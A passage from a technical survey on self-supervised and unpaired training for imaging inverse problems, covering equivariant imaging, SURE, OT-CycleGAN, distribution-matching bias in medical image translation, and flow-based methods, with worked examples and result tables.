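where $Q$ averages over all the forward models that could have left $A_1$ as the visible part. If $Q$ is invertible, the best generator returns the average of all $x$ compatible with $y_1$, weighted by their probability. Training on pairs $(y_1, x)$ would give the same result, yet no $x$ was available.

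Missing pixels make $Q$ easy to compute. Let each pixel be recorded with probability $p$, and let each recorded pixel stay visible with probability $q$. The weight on a pixel that the generator doesn't receive is

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq} ,$$

the probability that the camera recorded it anyway. With $p = q = 0.5$ this is one third, so errors in unseen pixels count, only less. If the camera never records a certain pixel, then $p = 0$, the weight is zero, and the generator can put anything there.

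Splitting makes the generator work from less than the full measurement, though averaging its outputs over many splits partly makes up for this. The multi-operator imaging loss instead uses all of $y$. The generator reconstructs $x$ from $y$, then reconstructs it again from a measurement of the first reconstruction under a different forward model from the collection. The loss penalises any disagreement between the two reconstructions. Tachella and Davies note that this loss has no comparable equivalence to training on pairs.

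### Symmetry as a source of extra forward models

Often there is only one scanner with one null space. Chen and colleagues showed that a symmetry of the plausible images can then stand in for the missing scanners. Suppose that turning a plausible image always gives another plausible image, as is reasonable for CT slices of organs that may lie at any angle. Write $T$ for the rotation matrix. Then

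$$y = Ax = (AT)(T^{-1}x) ,$$

and $T^{-1}x$ is plausible too. The reading that the scanner $A$ made of one image is also the reading that a scanner $AT$ would make of another. With 360 rotations, one scanner provides the views of 360.

Tachella and Davies illustrate the idea with photographs of cats behind a fixed mask. If every cat sits in the same place and the mask covers its head, no photograph shows a head. If cats can sit anywhere, the mask covers different parts of different cats, and the photographs together show the whole animal.

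*Equivariant imaging*, the method of Chen and colleagues, turns this into a loss. Each training step works as follows.

1. Reconstruct an image from a measurement, $x^{(1)} = g(y)$.
2. Choose a transformation $T$ at random and apply it, $x^{(2)} = T x^{(1)}$.
3. Measure the transformed image with the forward model and reconstruct it, $x^{(3)} = g(A x^{(2)})$.
4. Adjust the generator to reduce

$$\lVert A x^{(1)} - y \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert x^{(3)} - x^{(2)} \rVert^2 .$$

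The first term is the round-trip loss. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, requires that rotating an image before measuring it rotates the reconstruction by the same amount.

The sum $x_1 + x_2$ shows how the choice of symmetry matters. For $y = 4$, the pseudo-inverse returns $(2, 2)$. If the known symmetry is swapping the two numbers, the swap gives $(2, 2)$ again, which sums to 4, so the pseudo-inverse returns $(2, 2)$. The second term is zero, and training leaves the pseudo-inverse unchanged. If the symmetry is instead flipping the sign of $x_2$, the flip gives $(2, -2)$, which sums to 0, so the pseudo-inverse returns $(0, 0)$. The second term is then $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$, and the pseudo-inverse is no longer a solution.

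Chen and colleagues express the difference as a condition on rank. If there are $K$ transformations, the stacked matrix

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} AT_1 \\ \vdots \\ AT_K \end{bmatrix}$$

must have rank $n$. The proof imagines the best possible case, in which the scanner measures one image under every transformation. The combined reading is $Mx$, and it determines $x$ only if $M$ has full rank. Counting the identity as one of the transformations, the swap and the sign flip give

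$$M_{\text{swap}} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{flip}} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix},$$

with ranks 1 and 2.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient, and the sign flip is a counterexample. Suppose the plausible set is $(4, 2)$ and $(4, -2)$, whose sums are 6 and 2. The pairs $(6, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$ have the same sums, and flipping the sign of $x_2$ leaves them unchanged. A generator that always returns $(y, 0)$ therefore has zero loss in both terms and is wrong every time. Chen and colleagues mention a more realistic case, a camera that records a single fixed pixel of each image. If the images are symmetric under shifts, $M$ has full rank, but one pixel per image might not be enough to learn a complicated set.

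Even the rank condition rules out some natural choices. Photographs are roughly symmetric under shifts, but shifts don't help with any forward model that records Fourier coefficients. Shifting an image changes the phase of each coefficient but moves no content between coefficients. A coefficient the scanner misses is still missing after the shift, so every $AT$ has the same null space. This affects MRI, deblurring and super-resolution. CT has the same problem with shifts, which is why Chen and colleagues used rotations.

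A transformation adds no information if it commutes with $A^{\top}A$. Tachella and Davies discuss several cases. Rotations can help in MRI when the scanner skips whole lines of coefficients, because the skipped lines run in a particular direction. Neither shifts nor rotations help with a blur that is equal in all directions, but changes of scale can. For a recording whose loud passages have been clipped, changes of amplitude are useful, because a quieter version of a plausible sound is also plausible and may not be clipped.

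### The sparse-view CT experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 100 clinical CT images from 69 patients, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. They used 90 images for training and 10 for testing. For each image, they simulated 50 X-ray views, too few to determine its 16,384 pixels. The transformations were the 360 rotations by whole degrees. Every trained method used the same network architecture.

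| Training | PSNR on test images (dB) |
|---|---|
| None (standard filtered back-projection) | 30.24 |
| Round-trip consistency alone | 31.01 |
| Equivariant imaging | 36.94 |
| Paired examples | 38.17 |
| Paired examples plus the equivariance term | 38.79 |

Consistency alone barely improved on the standard reconstruction. Adding the equivariance term raised the score by 5.93 dB, which cut the squared error to about a quarter, and left it 1.23 dB below training on pairs. The score was not sensitive to $\alpha$ between 1 and 100, but fell to 33.31 dB at 1,000. With shifts as the symmetry, the score on the photographs with missing pixels rose from 5.84 to 25.14 dB, compared with 26.51 dB for paired training.

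The comparison slightly favors equivariant imaging, because the network trained on pairs didn't use the symmetry. When it did, it scored 38.79 dB, so the loss in quality from having no clean images was nearer 1.9 dB. The measurements also came from the same forward model that training used, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when that model is wrong.

### Sufficient conditions

Later theory says when the measurements do determine the set of plausible images. Suppose that this set has dimension $d$, roughly the number of independent ways in which a plausible image can vary. According to the theorems that Tachella and Davies collect, $K$ unrelated forward models suffice if

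$$m > d + \frac{n}{K} .$$

For a single forward model with a cyclic group of $K$ symmetries, such as rotations by equal steps, the condition in the best case is

$$m > 2d + \frac{n}{K} + 1 .$$

For the CT images, $n = 16{,}384$ and $K = 360$. If we suppose for illustration that $d = 1{,}000$, the second condition requires 2,047 measurements. When the plausible set is known in advance, 2,001 measurements guarantee exact recovery, so in this theory doing without clean images requires only 46 more.

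The theorems hold for almost every matrix $A$, but a particular scanner could be an exception, and nobody knows $d$ for CT slices. The theorems also show only that unlimited noiseless data would determine the plausible set, not that a network trained on the equivariant imaging loss will find it.

That loss also assumes that each measurement has only one plausible explanation. If $(2, 2)$ and $(4, 0)$ are both plausible, no generator can return both when it receives 4, and the best average answer will generally violate the equivariance term. *Equivariant splitting*, a more recent method that Tachella and Davies describe, avoids this assumption by combining the symmetry with a splitting loss:

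$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert AT_k\, g(y_1, A_1T_k) - y \rVert^2 .$$

The generator receives part of the measurement, treats it as coming from a transformed scanner, and has to predict the rest. If the images and their transformed versions are equally probable, and the matrix $Q$ for the transformed scanners is invertible, then at the minimum the generator again outputs the average of the plausible $x$ given the visible part. Equal probability is a stronger requirement than plausibility. For example, patients can lie at any angle in a scanner, but they usually lie on their backs, so some rotated images are plausible but less probable.

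If the architecture already guarantees that $g(y, AT) = T^{-1}g(y, A)$, all the terms in the sum are equal, so the ordinary splitting loss with one forward model is enough. But such an architecture can't replace the splitting, because the pseudo-inverse also satisfies this equation and is perfectly consistent, yet recovers nothing in the null space.

When several quite different images fit a measurement, a user may need the whole *posterior distribution* (the probability of each $x$ given $y$) rather than a single average. A later section covers posterior distributions.

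### Noisy measurements

So far consistency has been incomplete but correct. With noise it becomes the wrong goal, since fitting $y$ exactly means fitting the noise too, as noted earlier. Let $u = f(x^{*})$ be the clean reading, let $y = u + \varepsilon$, and write $h(y) = f(g(y))$ for the result of the round trip. If the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the $m$ readings, then

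$$\mathbb{E}\lVert h(y) - y \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert h(y) - u \rVert^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon^{\top}h(y)\right] + m\sigma^2 .$$

The first term on the right is the error that matters. The second lowers the measured loss whenever the output follows the noise.

The standard correction is *Stein's unbiased risk estimate* (SURE). A lemma by the statistician Charles Stein replaces the correlation with the unknown noise by a quantity that needs only $h$ and $\sigma$:

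$$\mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon^{\top}h(y)\right] = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial y_i}\right].$$

If changing a reading changes the corresponding output by the same amount, the generator is copying that reading, noise included. Adding the term back gives the corrected loss

$$\lVert h(y) - y \rVert^2 + 2\sigma^2\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial y_i} - m\sigma^2 ,$$

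whose expected value is exactly $\mathbb{E}\lVert h(y) - u\rVert^2$. For a perfectly consistent generator, $h(y) = y$, the first term is zero and each derivative is 1, so the loss is $m\sigma^2$. A generator that smooths out some of the noise can do better. In practice a program estimates the sum of derivatives by adding a tiny random disturbance to $y$ and running the round trip a second time.

With two independent recordings of the same object, as in the sonar example, training doesn't need a formula for the noise. The generator can't predict the second recording's noise from the first recording, so as long as that noise averages to zero, its best prediction is the clean signal.

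If the noise is Gaussian with known variance, a single recording can be made into two. Draw fresh noise $\omega$ with the same variance and set

$$y_1 = y + a\omega, \qquad y_2 = y - \frac{\omega}{a} .$$

The errors in $y_1$ and $y_2$ have covariance $\sigma^2 - \sigma^2 = 0$, so they are independent if the noise is Gaussian. Training then uses $y_1$ as the input and $y_2$ as the target. The settings that Tachella and Davies recommend increase the input's noise variance by roughly 5% to 25%. As $a$ approaches zero, the method becomes equivalent to SURE.

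None of these corrections constrains the null space, because they compare only readings. *Robust equivariant imaging* therefore combines SURE with the equivariance term, and adds simulated noise when it measures the rotated image. In *Equivariance2Inverse*, Schut, Graas and colleagues (2025) compared it with several alternatives on simulated CT scans of foam. One alternative, which doesn't require knowing the noise level, hides a quarter of the X-ray projections and trains the generator to predict them from the rest. Their own method hides one projection at a time and adds an equivariance term. The scores are PSNR in decibels.

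| Training | All angles | Half the angles | All angles, blurred detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | 25.74 | 19.36 | 1.40 |
| Robust equivariant imaging | 26.80 | 20.32 | 14.44 |
| Hidden projections | 25.48 | 18.95 | 20.46 |
| Equivariance2Inverse | 26.29 | 22.42 | 20.35 |
| Paired examples | 29.89 | 23.36 | 28.95 |

With half the angles missing, Equivariance2Inverse came within a decibel of paired training and scored 3.5 dB higher than training with hidden projections alone. Some of that 3.5 dB may come from the different way it hides projections. Adding the equivariance term to SURE raised the score by about 1 dB whether or not angles were missing, so part of the term's benefit in that case is probably unrelated to the null space.

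The last column shows the risk of relying on a noise model. In the first two columns, SURE used the exact noise distribution and beat hiding projections by less than half a decibel. In the third, light spread between neighbouring detector pixels, so their noise was not independent, and SURE lost 24 dB. Hiding whole projections was safer because the blur correlates noise within a projection but not between projections. SURE also scored lower than hiding projections on both of Schut and colleagues' real-scanner datasets, which a later section discusses.

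## Adding unpaired examples through a discriminator

The total weight of two parcels doesn't show how much each one weighs, but a list of both weights for other pairs can supply the missing information. An archive of good knee scans helps in the same way when a scan of a new knee is incomplete. Many images could fit the incomplete readings. The archive doesn't include a complete scan of that knee, but it shows which of those images look like knees.

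### How a discriminator works

A discriminator is a network $\varphi$ that gives each $x$ a score. Training alternates between two updates. One adjusts the discriminator to widen the gap between the scores of real examples and those of the generator's outputs, and the other adjusts the generator to narrow it. In the version that Sim and colleagues use, the gap is

$$W = \max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_x[\varphi(x)] - \mathbb{E}_y[\varphi(g(y))] ,$$

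where $\varphi$ can be any function that changes by at most one unit per unit change in $x$ (a *1-Lipschitz* function). $W$ is called the 1-Wasserstein distance. It equals the average distance by which one would have to move the generated $x$ to turn their distribution into the real one.

Suppose that real parcels come in pairs of equal weight, but the generator returns $(y/2 + t,\; y/2 - t)$ for some fixed $t$. The round-trip loss is zero for every $t$. If the totals have the same distribution in both collections, the best discriminator is $\varphi(x) = -|x_1 - x_2|/\sqrt{2}$, which is minus the distance from the line of equal weights. Real pairs score 0 and generated pairs score $-\sqrt{2}\,|t|$, so $W = \sqrt{2}\,|t|$. The discriminator therefore provides the information about the null space that the round-trip loss lacks, because the generator can reduce $W$ only by moving $t$ towards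 zero.

The round-trip loss is still necessary because $W$ compares only whole collections. A generator that ignored the total and returned a random pair from the list would also have $W = 0$.

The choice of distance matters because realistic images fill only a thin region of the space of all possible pixel values, and a generator's early outputs usually lie outside it. Carioni and colleagues give the example of two parallel line segments a distance $s$ apart. The total variation distance between them is 2 for every nonzero $s$, so it doesn't indicate which way to move. The 1-Wasserstein distance is $|s|$, which shrinks steadily as the segments approach each other.

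### Deriving the loss from optimal transport

Sim and colleagues derive their method, OT-CycleGAN, from *optimal transport*, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. They define the cost of pairing an image $x$ with a measurement $y$ as

$$c(x, y) = \lVert y - f(x) \rVert + \lVert g(y) - x \rVert .$$

A pair is cheap if $x$ explains $y$ and the generator returns $x$ when given $y$. Nobody knows the true pairs, so the method considers every joint distribution $\pi$ of pairs in which the images follow the distribution of real $x$ and the measurements follow that of real $y$. The transport cost is the average for the cheapest one,

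$$K(\theta) = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\left[\, c(x,y) \,\right],$$

and training adjusts the generator's parameters $\theta$ to reduce it.

Searching over $\pi$ directly is impractical, since $\pi$ is a distribution over pairs of images and the best one changes whenever the generator does. Kantorovich's duality theorem replaces the search over pairings with a search over scoring functions:

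$$K = \max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_x[\varphi(x)] + \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\min_{x}\big(c(x,y) - \varphi(x)\big)\Big] .$$

The inner minimum has no simple formula for this cost. Sim and colleagues therefore substitute $x = g(y)$ for the minimising $x$. They do the same in the mirror-image formula, which has a scoring function $\psi$ for measurements and where they substitute $y = f(x)$. Averaging the two results gives a cycle loss and a discriminator loss:

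$$\ell_{\text{cycle}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_y\lVert y - f(g(y)) \rVert ,$$

$$\ell_{\text{disc}} = \tfrac12 \max_{\varphi}\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\varphi(x)] - \mathbb{E}_y[\varphi(g(y))]\big) + \tfrac12 \max_{\psi}\big(\mathbb{E}_y[\psi(y)] - \mathbb{E}_x[\psi(f(x))]\big) .$$

These are the components of CycleGAN. One cycle term is the round-trip loss, and the other, the *reverse cycle term*, starts from a real image. The discriminators are $\varphi$ for images and $\psi$ for measurements. Training minimises $\ell_{\text{disc}} + \gamma\,\ell_{\text{cycle}}$, where $\gamma$ is a weight.

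Sim and colleagues state that $\ell_{\text{disc}} \le K \le \ell_{\text{disc}} + \ell_{\text{cycle}}$, which would put $\ell_{\text{disc}} + \frac12\ell_{\text{cycle}}$ within $\frac12\ell_{\text{cycle}}$ of the true transport cost. This error bound is zero only if $f$ is one-to-one on the data. If two real images produce the same measurement, the generator can return at most one of them, so the reverse cycle term can't be zero. For example, the pairs $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ both have the total 4. If they are equally common, the average error is at least $\sqrt{2}$ whatever the generator returns.

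The upper bound also fails in a simple case. Let every $x$ be 0 and every $y$ be 1, and let $f$ and $g$ return their inputs unchanged. Both cycle terms are zero, so the bound implies $K = \ell_{\text{disc}}$. But the only possible pairing gives $K = |1-0| + |1-0| = 2$, while $\ell_{\text{disc}} = \frac12 + \frac12 = 1$. The proof restricts $\varphi$ and $\psi$ to 1-Lipschitz functions, which is correct for a single distance $\lVert x - y\rVert$ but too strict for a sum of two distances.

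The training loss survives this problem. Suppose $f$ changes by at most $L$ units per unit change in $x$. Pairing generated images with real ones as cheaply as possible then gives

$$K \le \mathbb{E}_y\lVert y - f(g(y)) \rVert + (1 + L)\,W ,$$

so a generator with zero round-trip loss and $W = 0$ does reach a transport cost of zero.

### One discriminator or two

The measurement discriminator $\psi$ appears only in $\mathbb{E}_y[\psi(y)] - \mathbb{E}_x[\psi(f(x))]$. When the forward model $f$ is known and fixed, this term doesn't depend on the generator $g$, so its gradient with respect to the generator's parameters is zero for any $\psi$. Sim and colleagues therefore drop this term, leaving one generator and one discriminator to train.

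The dropped term could still be useful as a check. It measures how much simulated measurements of real images differ from real measurements, so a large value would indicate either an error in $f$ or a difference between the two populations.

If $f$ is not fully known, its unknown part also has to be trained, and $\psi$ becomes necessary again. Sim and colleagues test three cases:

| Forward model | Trained besides the generator | Discriminators | Test problem |
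|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Nothing | One | Accelerated MRI |
| Blur with an unknown kernel | One 10 by 10 kernel | Two | Localisation microscopy |
| Unknown | A deep network | Two | Low-dose CT |

In the microscopy test, they had no sharp images to use as real $x$. Because the microscope images single glowing molecules, they used random sets of points instead. On two test sets, the estimated resolution was 30.33 and 27.82 nanometres, compared with 46.05 and 36.77 for ordinary CycleGAN and 35.24 and 32.68 for supervised training. But the supervised network had learned from the output of FALCON, another reconstruction algorithm, which itself scored 35.30 and 32.29. The resolution measure is computed without a true image, so it can't confirm that the structures are in the right places.

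In the CT test, where $f$ was completely unknown, the method was essentially ordinary CycleGAN. It raised PSNR from 31.30 to 38.20 dB on 421 test slices, while supervised training reached 38.66 dB. This is a good result for unpaired training, but the low-dose and standard-dose images came from a paired dataset, so the two populations were well matched.

### The MRI test

Only the MRI experiment has a known $f$. Sim and colleagues took 3,500 knee slices from fastMRI, a public collection of fully sampled scans, and used 3,000 for training and 500 for testing. They simulated fourfold acceleration by discarding Fourier coefficients in randomly chosen lines. All the trained methods used the same generator architecture. SSIM, in the last column, measures structural similarity to the true image, where 1 is a perfect match.

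| Method | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Undersampled input | 26.81 | 0.6419 |
| Ordinary CycleGAN | 25.01 | 0.4689 |
| Supervised training | 27.96 | 0.6419 |
| OT-CycleGAN | 28.17 | 0.6550 |

OT-CycleGAN scored 3.16 dB higher than ordinary CycleGAN, whose output images were worse than its inputs. This result supports using the known $f$ instead of learning a second network.

The comparison with supervised training is much less informative. The supervised network improved on its input by only 1.15 dB. In *NullFlow*, Shi, Chandler and colleagues (2026) trained a plain regression network for fourfold MRI that gained 11.42 dB, from 25.38 to 36.80. The experimental set-ups differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, and noise in the reference images may have limited the possible gain for Sim and colleagues. Even so, their supervised baseline looks weak, and a lead of 0.21 dB over it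 means little. Their table also gives the same SSIM, 0.6419, for the supervised network and the input, although their PSNRs differ. This is probably a copying error, and it makes the SSIM comparison unreliable.

The test is also less unsupervised than it appears. The reverse cycle term is regression on synthetic pairs, and because the measurements here came from applying $f$ to clean slices, those pairs were as good as real ones. Sim and colleagues report no version without the discriminator, so we can't tell how much it contributed. Because the test data were simulated with the same $f$ used in training, the test also can't reveal errors in $f$, a problem covered in a later section.

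### Wrong pairings

Matching the two collections doesn't determine which $x$ belongs to which $y$, because the separate distributions of $x$ and $y$ don't uniquely determine their joint distribution (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2026, *Diffusion Based Unpaired Data Learning for Inverse Problems*).

Two data points are enough to show how ordinary CycleGAN can scramble the pairing. Suppose the real $x$ values are 1 and 2 and the true process multiplies by 10, so the measurements are 10 and 20. If the generator swaps the answers, with $g(10) = 2$ and $g(20) = 1$, and the learned return network swaps them back, with $h(2) = 10$ and $h(1) = 20$, then all the losses are at their best possible values even though both answers are wrong.

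A fixed $f$ rules out this swap because it maps $g(10) = 2$ to 20, giving a round-trip error of 10. More generally, if $f$ is one-to-one on the real $x$ and there is no noise, a generator that returns only real $x$ and has zero round-trip loss must return the right $x$ every time.

If $f$ isn't one-to-one, a wrong pairing can satisfy both losses again. Suppose two customers bring parcels weighing $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, and a slightly noisy scale reads 3.99 for the first customer and 4.01 for the second. A generator that returns $(1, 3)$ for 3.99 and $(3, 1)$ for 4.01 misses each total by only 0.01, which is within the noise. Its outputs match the real collection perfectly, but both customers get the wrong weights. The correct generator has the same round-trip loss and the same $W$. The reverse cycle term can't distinguish the two generators either, because both real pairs total 4.

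### Hidden signals

CycleGAN's hidden signals, described earlier, also let it satisfy the losses without learning the right correspondence. Chu and colleagues attribute them to aerial photographs containing more detail than street maps. Many photographs, with different roof colours or trees in different places, match the same map, so no one-to-one translation exists. The cycle loss still penalises every detail missing from the reconstructed photograph, so the generators can lower it by hiding those details in the map.

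Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a field in a photograph, then did the same at another position, and recorded how each tree changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, the return network drew both trees. For virtually any map, they could also find a change too small to see that made the return network produce a photograph of their choice.

With a fixed $f$, the generator can't train its own decoder. It also can't hide much information in a faint signal if $f$ is a normalised blur or the Fourier sampling in MRI, because a change in $x$ then produces a change in $y$ that is no larger overall. A neural network surrogate, however, may respond strongly to an invisible change in $x$. A later section covers generators that exploit this.

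The reverse cycle term can still train the generator to depend on faint traces in the measurement. For example, a blur might reduce a fine texture to a thousandth of its strength. If the simulated measurement contains no noise, the generator can learn to amplify that trace a thousandfold, and it would then amplify the noise in a real measurement by the same factor. Adding realistic noise to the simulated measurements during training discourages this.

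A fixed $f$ also doesn't restore the detail it discards. Suppose $f$ turns photographs into maps and loses the dots on a roof. Regression alone would tend to produce a blurred compromise between the possible roofs. The discriminator penalises blur, so the generator can improve its score by inventing dots. The generated photograph would look realistic and agree with the map, but the dots could be in the wrong places.

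### When the real examples come from another population

The discriminator pushes the generator towards the population that the unpaired examples came from. Suppose 90% of the weighed parcels in an archive are $(3, 1)$ and 10% are $(1, 3)$, both totalling 4, while the two are equally common among new customers. A generator that matches the archive returns $(1, 3)$ for only 10% of the new customers, although it is correct for 50%, so at least 40% of all answers are wrong. Neither the verifier loss nor the discriminator loss shows these errors, because every answer has the correct total and the answers occur in the same proportions as in the archive.

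Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, tested this effect on brain tumours. They trained networks to convert one type of MRI image (FLAIR) into another (T1), using synthetic scans so that they could compare each translation with the correct T1 image. For CycleGAN, half of the FLAIR training images showed tumours, and they varied the share among the T1 images from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They then used a separate classifier to detect tumours in the translations of 300 new scans.

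As the share of images with tumours in the T1 training set rose, the classifier labelled a larger share of the translated images as tumours. The CycleGAN trained only on healthy T1 images removed tumours from the scans, and the one trained only on T1 images with tumours added them to healthy brains. The classifier was only 80% accurate, but tumours also visibly appear and grow in the translated images as the training share increases.

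Cohen and colleagues also trained two networks on paired images. One used a discriminator that received the input and output together, and its translations still varied with the share of tumours in the training set. The other used plain pixel-by-pixel regression and had the least bias, failing mainly when its training set contained no tumours. They recommend against diagnosing from images translated by distribution matching unless there is a proper way to verify them.

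Their CycleGAN didn't use a known forward model in either direction. A known $f$ would limit the bias to features that the measurement doesn't determine. If a tumour clearly affects the readings, removing it raises the round-trip loss, and the weight $\gamma$ determines how strongly this penalty counteracts the discriminator. If the tumour lies in the null space of $f$, removing it doesn't change the round-trip loss, so there is no penalty to counteract the discriminator.

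One remedy is *unbalanced* optimal transport, which penalises a mismatch between the two distributions without forbidding it. *UOTIP* (Lee, Lee and Choi, 2026) uses this method, so a type of image that makes up 20% of the measurements can correspond to one that makes up 30% of the clean collection. Its learned scoring function still acts as a discriminator. In tests on four restoration tasks and two sets of photographs, UOTIP had a higher PSNR than three other transport methods in seven of the eight combinations.

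Reweighting can only change the proportions of what is in the archive, so it can't add tumours to an archive that has none. Lee and colleagues also add a term $\lVert y - x\rVert^2$ to the transport cost, and prove that with enough weight it makes the best mapping unique. The term favours answers that resemble the degraded measurement, but this is a convention for choosing among pairings, and the true pairing need not follow it.

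### Diffusion and flow models

Bao and colleagues note that adversarial training can be unstable and can lead to *mode collapse*, in which the generator's outputs cover only part of the variety in the real data. Many recent methods instead learn the distribution of real $x$ with a diffusion or flow model. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from real examples in small steps. A flow-matching model learns a velocity at each point between random noise and real data, and following the velocities turns noise into a realistic $x$. Both learn by regression on noisy versions of real examples, with no opposing network.

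With a known linear $f$, the generator doesn't need a round-trip loss either. NullFlow's output has the perfectly consistent form derived earlier,

$$x = A^{\dagger}y + P\,u ,$$

where $u$ comes from the network and $P$ removes everything outside the null space. Shi and colleagues assume that the measurement is noiseless. They train the network on clean images and their measurements. Their MRI results, at fourfold and eightfold acceleration, include LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference on which lower is better. FLOWER, in the table, is a method that combines a pretrained flow model with $f$ at test time.

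| Method | Network runs per image | PSNR, 4× | LPIPS, 4× | PSNR, 8× | LPIPS, 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 1 | 36.80 | 0.070 | 33.88 | 0.117 |
| FLOWER | 500 | 35.16 | 0.023 | 29.21 | 0.063 |
| NullFlow | 1 | 33.54 | 0.049 | 29.95 | 0.106 |

Plain regression on pairs has the highest PSNR at both settings, so someone with clean images and an accurate $f$ has little reason to add a discriminator if average accuracy is the goal. The flow methods produce more realistic but somewhat less accurate images. NullFlow takes 0.08 seconds per image and FLOWER takes 7.48.

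FLOWER is more flexible because it learns only the prior in advance, so the same model can work with many scanners. *Plug-and-Play ADMM for Inverse Problems with Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) develops this approach further. It alternates between a step that improves the fit to $y$ and a step that applies the prior. The first step can move the image off the paths on which the flow model learned its velocities, so the method adds a correction to bring it back. Such methods do not train a generator for the inverse problem and have to iterate for each new measurement.

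Flow models can also replace the measurement discriminator when $f$ is unknown. *Unsupervised Imaging Inverse Problems with Diffusion Distribution Matching* (2025) learns an explicit forward model this way and describes its training as more stable and easier than adversarial training. One flow model learns the distribution of real measurements and then stays fixed. Another learns the distribution of clean images after the current candidate for $f$ has degraded them. The difference between their velocities gives the direction to adjust the candidate. The second flow model must keep training as the candidate changes, much as a discriminator must as its generator changes, but it learns by regression.

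*Reconstruction-Aware Distribution Matching for Inverse Problems with Unpaired Data* (Ryckeboer, Meanti and Mairal, 2026) shows that comparing measurements alone is a weak test of $f$. Let $\rho$ be the signal-to-noise ratio of one image component after degradation. When $\rho$ is small, the information in the measurements about an error in that component of $f$ shrinks like $\rho^2$, but the error's effect on the reconstruction shrinks only like $\rho$. At $\rho = 0.01$, these factors are 0.0001 and 0.01. Two candidates for $f$ can therefore produce almost identical measurements but noticeably different reconstructions.

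To solve this, they also restore the real measurements with the candidate $f$ and compare the results with clean images. This comparison is biased, because even the correct $f$ can't restore everything that the degradation removed. They therefore limit its influence so that the combined update never opposes the update from the measurement comparison. The method recovered more accurate forward models than comparing measurements alone. However, it assumes that the clean images represent the population behind the measurements, so it doesn't avoid the bias that Cohen and colleagues found.

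When the noise is unknown, Bao and colleagues add Gaussian noise to a real measurement until it resembles a clean image with Gaussian noise added, then remove the noise with a diffusion model trained on clean images. They use the result as a substitute for the measurement's missing clean partner. This is exact if the original noise is Gaussian with equal variance in every pixel and they choose the matching noise level. Otherwise, adding too little noise leaves the measurement looking unlike any noisy clean image, and adding too much erases the information that identifies its true partner.

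## Generating a distribution of answers instead of one

When several answers fit the same $y$, a generator with a random input, $x = g(y, z)$, could return a different one for each value of $z$. Training on the round-trip loss alone doesn't make it do so.

### Why the noise input goes unused

Let $q(x \mid y)$ be the distribution of outputs that the generator produces for a fixed $y$ as $z$ varies. The round-trip loss for that $y$ is

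$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\lVert y - f(x) \rVert^2 ,$$

an average in which each output is scored separately. If one $x$ has the lowest error, the best distribution returns that $x$ every time. If several tie, every distribution over them ties too, including one that always returns the same $x$.

The parcels show what gradient descent does with such a tie. Let $x_1 = a_1 + b_1 z$ and $x_2 = a_2 + b_2 z$, where $z$ is standard normal and $f$ is the sum. The loss is

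$$(y - a_1 - a_2)^2 + (b_1 + b_2)^2 .$$

Its derivative is the same for $b_1$ and $b_2$, so each training step changes both by the same amount and $b_1 - b_2$ stays constant. Starting from 0.3 and 0.1, they end at 0.1 and −0.1. Training has removed the noise from the sum, but the difference $x_1 - x_2$ still varies only as much as it did under the initial weights. Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, would shrink this remaining variation towards zero.

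A tandem network gives only one design per target, so an engineer who finds that design too hard to manufacture has no other to try. Ren, Padilla and Malof (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Inverse Models over time, and the Neural-Adjoint method*, use the random input $z$ to search for better designs. They draw $T$ values of $z$, simulate all the resulting designs and keep the best. A larger $T$ doesn't help a tandem network, because its design for a given target stays the same.

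In inference, a single answer doesn't show how uncertain it is. Sun and Bouman (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Imaging*, reconstruct images of black holes from sparse radio-telescope data. They point out that the images consistent with such data sometimes lead to different scientific interpretations. A single reconstruction doesn't show which of its features the data require.

### The variational objective

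To return answers in the right proportions, the generator needs a target distribution. This is the posterior, which Bayes' rule gives as

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, p(x)}{p(y)} .$$

Here $p(x)$ is the prior, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of measuring $y$ if the object is $x$. The forward model and a noise model determine $p(y \mid x)$. For Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each reading, $-\log p(y \mid x)$ is $\lVert y - f(x)\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant.

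The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from $q$ to $p$,

$$D(q \,\Vert\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log q(x) - \log p(x)\right],$$

is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Substituting the posterior for $p$ gives

$$D\big(q(x \mid y) \,\Vert\, p(x \mid y)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log q(x \mid y) - \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(x)\right] + \log p(y) .$$

The last term doesn't depend on the generator. Dropping the constants and averaging over the available inputs leaves the *variational objective*,

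$$\mathbb{E}_y\left[\, \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\lVert y - f(x) \rVert^2 + D\big(q(x \mid y) \,\Vert\, p(x)\big) \right].$$

The first part is the round-trip loss, weighted less as the noise increases. The second part penalises the generator for departing from the prior. Computing both parts requires inputs $y$, the forward model, the noise variance and a prior, but not the correct $x$ for any $y$.

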